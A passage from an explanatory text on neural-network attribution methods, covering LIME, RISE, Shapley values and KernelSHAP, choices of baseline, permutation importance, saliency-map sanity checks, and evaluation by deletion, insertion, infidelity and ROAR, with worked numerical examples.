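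The X-ray with two marks shows how much LIME's result depends on *σ*. There are four possible masks: cover nothing, the left mark, the right mark or both. If each mask is counted once and *D*² is the number of marks covered, the regression gives each mark a weight of 0.5 when *σ* is very large, 0.27 when *σ* = 1 and 0.02 when *σ* = 0.5. Only covering both marks reveals their influence, but that masked input is also the farthest from the original. As *σ* shrinks, it counts for less, and LIME approaches leave-one-out.

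Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two other limits. Some behaviour does not correspond to any group of super-pixels, such as labelling sepia-toned photographs "retro". A linear surrogate may also fit poorly if the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the input. The analyst can measure this second problem by checking how well the surrogate predicts the network's outputs on the masked inputs.

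### RISE averages over random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) does not use a surrogate. Petsiuk and colleagues defined a pixel's importance as the network's average output over all random masks that keep that pixel. To make each mask, they switched the cells of a 7 × 7 grid on or off at random, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. Masking single pixels independently would have needed far more samples, and small scattered changes can also mislead a classifier. They used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also used 4,000 masks when it applied RISE to check explanations that depend on a network's internals.

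RISE correctly scores both marks on the X-ray higher than the rest of the image. If each mask keeps each mark with a probability of one half, the average output is 1 over the masks that leave a given mark visible, so that mark scores 1. A patch with no effect on the network scores 0.75, the average output over all the masks. A score well above zero therefore doesn't show that a pixel influences the output, and the analyst has to compare it with the scores of other pixels.

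### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. Applied to a model, it adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present. With *d* features in the full set *N*, the value of feature *i* is

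*φ*_i = Σ over all *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Deng and colleagues point out that many masking methods follow this pattern but use different weights. Leave-one-out, for example, puts all the weight on the case where every other feature is present.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Suppose a model outputs 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and this beetle has the right temperature and both mutations. There are six orders in which to add the features:

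| Order of arrival | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, mutation 1, mutation 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature, mutation 2, mutation 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutation 1, temperature, mutation 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutation 2, temperature, mutation 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutation 1, mutation 2, temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutation 2, mutation 1, temperature | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

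Leave-one-out would give 1 to the temperature and 0 to both mutations. Kumar and colleagues use the beetle example to argue against Shapley values, because people prefer to explain an outcome by what was necessary for it, and only the temperature was necessary here. Leave-one-out fits that preference, but its two zeros would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model uses the mutations at all.

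The Shapley value is the only division of the output that satisfies four axioms, which are close relatives of the ones behind Integrated Gradients:

- Efficiency: the values add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(nothing), which is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two features that always make the same difference get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each.

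Additivity is the hardest to justify. Kumar and colleagues cite game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient", and show that it can lead to equal credit for all features, whatever their sizes, in a model that multiplies its features together. This happens if the features are independent and average zero, and random values from the data stand in for absent ones, because *v*(*S*) is then zero unless every feature is present. Inputs of 10, 1 and 0.1 would each get one third of the credit.

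*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions, Shapley values give zero to a feature that is relevant to a prediction and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. The paper defines relevance logically, by which feature values are enough to guarantee the prediction. Shapley values instead average a feature's effect over the orders in which features can be added, so the proof counts most against reading them as a list of the features a prediction needed.

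### SHAP and KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought LIME and Shapley values together. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods all describe a prediction with the same kind of surrogate:

*g*(*z*) = *φ*₀ + *φ*₁*z*₁ + … + *φ*_d*z*_d

Here *z*_i is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is masked. They argued that only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the surrogate matches the prediction exactly, missing features get a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature counts for more. They called the result SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

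Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in the proof. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order has the same three properties, but for the product of three features it gives all the credit to the last one added. The proof therefore needs symmetry as a separate requirement, which is easy to add because most people would want it anyway.

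The more practical result was KernelSHAP, which calculates Shapley values with LIME's regression. It drops the preference for few features and replaces the closeness weight with one that depends on *k*, the number of features a mask keeps:

weight = (*d* − 1) / [(number of masks that keep *k* features) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)]

Kernel SHAP's formula would give infinite weight to the masks that keep every feature or none, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two. With 15 features, a mask that keeps or removes just one counts about 1,700 times as much as a mask that keeps seven. LIME instead gives high weight only to masks that leave the input nearly intact.

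For the beetle's three features, the formula gives each of the six remaining masks a weight of one third, so the Shapley values are the least-squares fit among scores that add up to 1. The fit is still poor, since the surrogate predicts 2/3 for the right temperature without any mutation, where the model outputs 0. Even the best additive summary of an interaction can therefore describe it badly.

An exact calculation needs every mask, so KernelSHAP usually uses a sample of them. Lundberg and Lee found that fitting all the scores together took fewer runs of the model than estimating each one separately. Later researchers developed much faster algorithms.

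Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, asked people to divide the credit between two symptoms in a toy model of illness. The model gives a sickness score of 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither. For a patient with both, leave-one-out gives each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, are +1 each. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested, including LIME and DeepLIFT. This is evidence only that SHAP's attributions seem plausible to people, and only for models simple enough to describe in a sentence or two.

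### What should replace the missing features?

None of this settles what *v*(*S*) is, because that depends on how the analyst fills in the absent features. There are three common ways:

- From a fixed baseline: every absent feature takes its value from one reference input.
- From the overall data: the absent features take their values from randomly chosen cases, and the analyst averages the outputs. Researchers call these marginal or interventional Shapley values.
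- From consistent data: the analyst averages only over cases that match the features kept. These are conditional Shapley values.

Sarpong and Commey note that the second and third agree only if the features are independent of one another. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with the simplest possible case. A model has two inputs but uses only the first, so *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the results are:

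| Source of absent values | *v*(nothing) | *v*(*x*₁) | *v*(*x*₂) | *v*(both) | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall data | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Consistent data | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If masked features are filled in with values consistent with the visible ones, an *x*₂ of 1 means that *x*₁ is also 1, so *x*₂ gets credit although the model never uses it. Even if the two features agreed in only 75% of cases, *x*₂ would still get a credit of 0.125.

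Suppose that *x*₁ is the district where a loan applicant lives and *x*₂ is the applicant's race, in a town so segregated that the two always coincide. Two analysts can both calculate the Shapley values correctly, yet one reports that race has no influence on the model and the other reports that it has as much as the district.

### The case for each choice

Janzing and colleagues defend filling from the overall data. They argue that a model's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world. Measuring the effect of one input therefore means setting it and letting the others vary as they normally do. Selecting only the cases that match *x*₁ also shifts *x*₂, which mixes up the effects of the two. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values with consistent data, but KernelSHAP draws from the overall data because that is easier. Janzing and colleagues concluded that this shortcut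 was correct, not the definition, and that researchers who worked to bring the software closer to the definition were making it worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same problem in a real dataset of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten features, but filling from consistent data gave credit to the other seven too. They also found that the method fails when measurements are so precise that no two patients share a value. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so whichever is added first gets all the credit, and all ten end up with equal scores. Analysts can treat nearby values as matches, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as a match.

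Some researchers prefer a fixed baseline, partly because an analyst can fit it to the question. For someone refused a loan, the baseline can share the applicant's age and other unchangeable features and differ only in things the applicant could change. The unchangeable features then score zero, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline, and anyone reading the explanation has to understand what that choice implies.

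The argument for consistent data is that the other two choices can test the model on off-distribution inputs. In the two-feature example, filling from the overall data tests the model on (1, 0). The problem is worse for images. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels a dog, which would distort the explanation of every real dog image. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that revealing an oval region on a plain background can lead a classifier to predict "balloon" because the masking itself supplies evidence for that class.

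Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that two models can behave identically on all real data and still get different scores. A model that used only *x*₂ would make the same decisions as the one that used only *x*₁, but filling from the overall data would give all the credit to *x*₂ instead of *x*₁. They found a similar effect in a network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. After further training to suppress its dependence on sex, the network made the same prediction as before for 98.5% of the data. Its global Shapley value for sex fell to zero when they filled from the overall data, but changed little when they used consistent data.

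Supporters of each method have tested it in experiments where the correct answer was known, and both groups got the results they expected. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct score to be the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly what filling from the overall data computes. Frye and colleagues built an outlier detector for artificial data with 20 features. The outliers were cases in which the first five features broke the usual correlations, so an explanation counted as correct if those five scored highest. Filling from the overall data failed in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds with more, while filling with consistent data did far better. But the correct answer in that test was defined by correlations in the data. Each method worked well for a different question, and these experiments cannot settle which question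 researchers should ask.

Filling in masked features with values consistent with the rest has practical problems too. With *d* features, there can be 2^*d* conditional distributions to estimate, and usually no formula for any of them. *shapr* (2025), a software package for estimating them, warns that filling in values from the overall data can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for the estimation. Either way, the explanation depends on a second model, which can have its own errors.

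Kumar and colleagues also pointed out that the scores depend on which columns the analyst lists, a problem that better estimates would not fix. In the two-feature example, *x*₁ gets 0.5 if it is listed alone and 0.25 if *x*₂ is listed too. With ten identical columns, each would get 0.05. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different scores for a sensitive feature, depending on whether they counted its proxies as separate features.

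Some researchers have looked for a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) sets features independently, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but counts the model's outputs only on realistic inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how features affect one another in the world, so that a change in education could also change income, for example. The causal method requires a causal model, which analysts often lack.

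*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) treats the choice of replacement values for masked inputs as dependent on the purpose of the analysis, which seems the most reasonable view. A fixed baseline or values from the overall data can help test whether a program uses the race column, while values consistent with the unmasked inputs are better for testing whether its outputs reflect the information in that column, directly or through other columns. An attribution offered as evidence about race is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which kind of replacement was used.

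### Shuffling a column to measure global importance

Permutation importance, introduced by Leo Breiman in 2001, is a common measure of global importance. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each case receives another case's value, and records how much the model's average loss rises. The method works for any model and needs no retraining. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, the expected rise is twice the column's squared weight times its variance.

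Shuffling a feature is equivalent to filling it in from the overall data, and it produces the same unrealistic inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, note that shuffling pregnancy status in a medical table creates pregnant men. They tested the consequences on artificial data with ten features, five of which had a weight of 1 in the true formula. When two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked the pair above the other three in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. It often ranked the pair above a feature with a weight of 1.2 as well. In linear models, the ranking stayed correct.

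They traced the error to extrapolation. In a second test, the outcome depended only on *x*₁, which was correlated with a second feature, *x*₂. The forest had learned this well where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature was high and the other low, its trees based their predictions on the nearest data, so the output changed with *x*₂. Shuffling moved many cases into those corners, which made *x*₂ appear to matter. The score correctly reflected how the forest computed its output, but much of it came from inputs that would rarely occur in practice.

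Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason. One of their alternatives predicts each column from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, so a shuffled value still roughly fits its row. For two columns with a correlation of 0.95, this method alone left some points outside the range of the data, but first transforming the columns to follow a bell curve kept all the points inside. They proved that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a kind of dependence called a Gaussian copula, which real tables may lack.

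Restricted shuffling also measures only the information in a column that the other columns do not supply. If two columns are always equal, each predicts the other perfectly, which leaves no errors to shuffle. Both then score zero, including the one the model uses, just as the two marks on the X-ray did under leave-one-out. By contrast, Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that the effect of unrestricted shuffling on the predictions, measured as an average squared change, is zero only if the model does not depend on the column. An analyst can also shuffle the two equal columns together, which keeps each pair of values realistic but gives a single score for both.

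## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights change. Looking at the map does not show whether it would. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. They designed two tests to find out which methods produce maps that depend on what the network has learned.

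### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The weight test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues started at the output layer and worked back toward the input, drawing a new map at each stage, until every weight was random. They also randomized one layer at a time and left the rest unchanged. They tested Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and several small networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

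The label test uses a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it reproduces more than 95% of those labels. This network has memorised its training data and is no more accurate than chance on new images. If its saliency maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be showing how images relate to their correct labels.

The researchers compared maps by eye and with several measures. They calculated rank correlation, which shows whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order, both with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

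Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted these methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, failed. In the weight test, their maps did not change however many layers were random. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

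Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. A bird in one photograph remained recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the maps no longer matched on which pixels counted for the class and which against it. This change was not visible in the bird's outline. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the measure, and by SSIM its maps changed about as little as those of the two guided methods.

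### Why a map can look like an edge detector

One reason a saliency map can look similar regardless of what the network has learned is that some methods multiply by the input. The black background pixels of an MNIST digit have a value of 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape remains visible in the map.

Convolution is another. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single such layer, followed by a ReLU and a sum, and a one-dimensional version shows the effect. Suppose the unit at each pixel computes ReLU(−left − centre + right), with weights that nobody has trained. This is part of a row of pixels with an edge in the middle:

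| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the even areas, every unit receives a negative sum (−1 in the dark part, −3 in the bright part), so the ReLU outputs 0 and the slope is 0. Only the unit at pixel 4 receives a positive sum, −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so only the three pixels it covers have a nonzero slope. With other weights, the units in the even areas may all be on, which gives those pixels the same slope. The edge stands out if some units near it are off while those in the even areas are on, or the reverse. If every unit is on, as happens here with three positive weights, the slope is the same everywhere and the edge does not appear in the map.

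The edges of an object are also where a person expects to see highlights. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this invites confirmation bias.

### Is the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that an accurate map may look the same for a trained network and a random one. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks may respond mainly to the digit. Photographs with one centred object raise the same problem.

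Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. In another task, they added rectangles or circles to digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that each network was trained to name. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed these tests. Yona and Greenfeld judged the results by looking at example maps, which is less risky than usual because they knew where the highlights ought to be.

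*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two kinds of test that rank saliency methods differently. One blurs the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph and measures how far the network's prediction falls. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but it had done worse than all three on the weight-randomization test.

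Noise does well in the weight test. The test compares maps using SSIM, which depends on how two maps vary together, and two maps of random dots hardly vary together. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get close to the best possible score. The gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

Randomizing from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no higher layer can, so an accurate map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size and adds a positive amount to a unit with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of adding more,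 by Binder and colleagues' formula. Skip connections preserve even more of the original signals, and randomizing a layer of one network with skip connections left its class scores clearly correlated with the originals.

Intact lower layers explain why maps stay similar partway through the randomization test, but not why guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same once every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld's objection might explain that. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but advise using the test only to detect whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass.

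Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the randomization test. Their "smooth" version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. The averaging made plain gradients and SmoothGrad look less sensitive to the weights, but hardly affected guided backpropagation.

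Their "efficient" version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It calculates

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before,

where "after" means after randomizing the whole network. Entropy is low when most pixels have nearly the same score and high when the scores are spread evenly over their range. The idea is that a faithful map of a random network should be more disordered. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result. But a map of random numbers, which ought to come last, sometimes narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP.

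Hedström and colleagues also graded the tests themselves by checking whether small disturbances left the results alone and large ones changed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test averages 0.61 over their 16 settings, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65. The gains are modest, and all three tests are still too unreliable to settle which method is best. Every method they tried gave at least slightly different results when the weights changed, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

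A saliency map must depend on the network's weights to tell us anything about them, but a map that does depend on them can still be wrong. For example, a program that converted the weights into a meaningless pattern of dots would easily pass a test of whether its output changes with the weights.

Researchers still use the weight test as a score. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers and calculates one minus the absolute correlation between the maps from before and after, so pure noise would score close to the maximum. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting weather models, compares the trained model's map with maps from five randomized models and also with the raw input, which should reveal methods that mostly copy their input.

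### Two networks with the same outputs

A map can also change when it should stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made two networks that perform the same calculation on differently coded images. In one coding, pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The other subtracts 1 from every pixel, so they run from −1 to 0. To cancel the shift *m*, they changed only the bias of each unit in the first layer:

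new bias = old bias − *w*·*m*

A unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.6. In the other coding, the pixel is −0.2 and the bias is 2, so the unit again gives −0.4 + 2 = 1.6. Everything after that is identical, including the output.

The slope is 2 in both networks, but gradient times input gives 1.6 in one and −0.4 in the other. In a test on MNIST digits, plain gradients and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced different ones. SmoothGrad had the same fault whenever the method it averaged did. Guided backpropagation did as well as any method in this test but worst in the weight test, so neither test can replace the other.

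Integrated Gradients gives different maps for the two codings because a baseline of zero means black in one and white in the other. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest value in each coding as the baseline, the maps matched. This fix failed when they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps. Shifting the baseline by the same pattern would have restored the match, because the formula uses only the difference between the input and the baseline and the gradients at points between them. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust. An analyst using Integrated Gradients therefore has to know how the images were coded, and should specify the baseline as a picture rather than a number.

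### Similar inputs with different maps

Even with the same network and coding, two images that look the same and get the same prediction can have very different maps. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that barely visible changes to an image could turn its map into an arbitrary picture without changing the network's output. The paper traced this to curvature, or how quickly the slopes change from one input to the next.

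A function's slope can change sharply while its output barely changes. The curve *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.01 sin(100*x*) is a straight line with ripples too small to notice on most graphs. Its slope falls from 2 at *x* = 0 to 0 at *x* = 0.031, while its output rises by only 0.031. A gradient map would show the feature as very influential at the first point and irrelevant at the second.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive the general relationship for a network with one layer, *f*(*x*) = *H*(*w*·*x*), where *H* is a smooth function. The gradient is *H*′(*w*·*x*) times *w*. Moving from *x* to a nearby input *x*′ changes *H*′ by at most its greatest rate of change, |*H*″|, times the change in *w*·*x*. It follows that

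size of change in map ≤ max |*H*″| × ‖*w*‖² × ‖*x*′ − *x*‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Low curvature and small weights therefore guarantee a stable map. Integrated Gradients has a similar limit, which also depends on the distance to the baseline. ReLU networks fall outside the proof because they have sharp corners, where the slope jumps.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over nearby inputs, which evens out the slopes. On the rippled line, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 brings the average slope to between 0.99 and 1.01 everywhere. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that smoothing also makes maps more alike across networks trained on different parts of the same dataset. But more smoothing moves the maps further from the plain gradient, which they call a loss of fidelity. They suggest less smoothing for investigating one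 misclassified image and more for learning about the phenomenon behind the data. Moving away from the plain gradient isn't always a loss, though, since a slope of 1 describes the rippled line better than a slope of 2 or 0.

Developers can also train a network to respond more smoothly. Bhusal and colleagues tried adversarial training, which prepares a network for the most damaging small changes to its inputs. Adding noise to the images then changed the maps less, but changed them more relative to the change in the network's output. On Fashion MNIST, this relative instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1, and adding a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps reduced it only to 11.8. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 91% to 81% with or without the blurring.

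A map may also be unstable because it accurately reflects an unstable network. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual measures of robustness count the network's instability against the attribution method. These measures compare the maps of inputs that are numerically close, but the network may process such inputs very differently. When Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. Some measures keep only copies with the same predicted class as the original, but the network's score for that class can still change a lot.

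A newer measure for ranking saliency methods compares an input only with others that have a similar class score. Its developers tested it on well-trained networks and on deliberately undertrained ones. An older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth for the undertrained one, while the newer measure ranked the methods in the same order for both. This suggests that the newer measure depends less on the network, though a consistent ranking can still be wrong. The developers' examples count raw class scores as similar if they differ by up to 5, enough to change the odds of a class about 150-fold. Two inputs can also get the same score for different reasons. If a network relies on a scanner mark in either top corner of an X-ray, moving the mark from left to right leaves the output unchanged, but a faithful map has to change.

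## How are attributions scored when the right answer is unknown?

A map that passes the randomization tests can still be wrong, and satisfying axioms does not guarantee a correct map either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a method could satisfy several proposed axioms by giving every pixel the same score. Researchers have no correct map of an ordinary trained network to compare with, so they mostly remove features and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies.

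### Deletion and insertion

A deletion curve shows how the model's output falls as features are removed, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores. Bach and colleagues outlined an early version when they introduced LRP, and Petsiuk and colleagues turned it into a pair of scores in their work on RISE.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a bird. An analyst divides the photograph into four patches and covers them with grey one at a time. Map A ranks the patches head, body, branch, sky, and map B ranks them in the opposite order.

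| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (head first) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Map B (sky first) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.688 |

The analyst finds the area by averaging each pair of neighbouring values and then averaging the results. For map A, the area is (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.325. A steep early fall gives a small area, so map A has the better deletion score.

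An insertion curve shows the network's output as features are added to an empty image, highest-scoring first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Map A's insertion curve is 0.10, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, which is map B's deletion curve read backwards. Insertion tests whether the top features are enough to produce the output, while deletion tests whether the output needs them.

This mirror relation holds only if both curves use the same filler, but Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones. They started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, because patches with sharp edges on a plain background can look like objects. They used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

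Researchers who work on text often report two numbers instead of a curve, following a 2020 benchmark called ERASER:

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top features)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(the top features alone)

If the head and body are the top features, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good, and so is *low* sufficiency, which means that the top features alone nearly reproduce the output. The two scores can conflict. In the earlier X-ray, either of the two scanner marks is enough for the network to predict pneumonia, so the left mark alone scores 0 on both measures, which is perfect for sufficiency but the worst possible for comprehensiveness.

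### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that also checks their sizes. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that actually happens:

INFD(*Φ*, *f*, *x*) = E[(*I*·*Φ*(*f*, *x*) − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²]

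Here *Φ*(*f*, *x*) is the list of scores, and *I* is a random change that the analyst subtracts from the input. The product *I*·*Φ* is the sum of each feature's change times its score, and E is the average over the random changes. The best possible value is zero.

Take *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ again, with both inputs at 1. Suppose the analyst sets the first input, the second, or both to zero, each equally often. The output falls by 1 every time.

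| Scores | Predicted falls | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.33 |
| ½, ½ | ½, ½, 1 | 0.17 |
| ⅔, ⅔ | ⅔, ⅔, 1⅓ | 0.11 |

No pair of scores can do better than the last row, because the two features act jointly. Scores of 1 and 1 would be perfect if the analyst removed only one feature at a time, and any two scores that add up to 1 would be perfect if the analyst always removed both.

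Yeh and colleagues proved in general that the method with the lowest infidelity depends on how the input is changed. It is the plain gradient when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, leave-one-out when each change sets one feature to zero, and Shapley values when the changes follow KernelSHAP's weights (in the last two cases, after multiplying the scores by the input). A method can therefore rank first because the analyst tested it on the kind of change it was designed for.

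### When removal confuses the network

Covering the bird's head with a grey square lowers the output, but this does not prove that the network relied on the head. The training photographs contained no grey squares, and an input unlike the training data can lower the output by itself.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information was still there, so the first network must have failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

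They also built artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy held until they had removed all the useless features, 75% of the total, and started on the informative ones.

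### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues called their remedy ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, repeating the training five times. A good ranking should remove what a network needs, so lower accuracy is better. They used three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and by an edge detector, neither of which uses the network. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels:

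| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse in some cases. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest when applied to plain gradients left accuracy at 65.0%, almost as high as for intact photographs. Two variants did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging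 them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

How the methods handled negative scores explains a small part of this. The three basic methods ranked pixels by signed score, so the pixels that counted most strongly against the class came last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, these methods slightly outperformed random removal. The researchers could not explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

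### What ROAR measures instead

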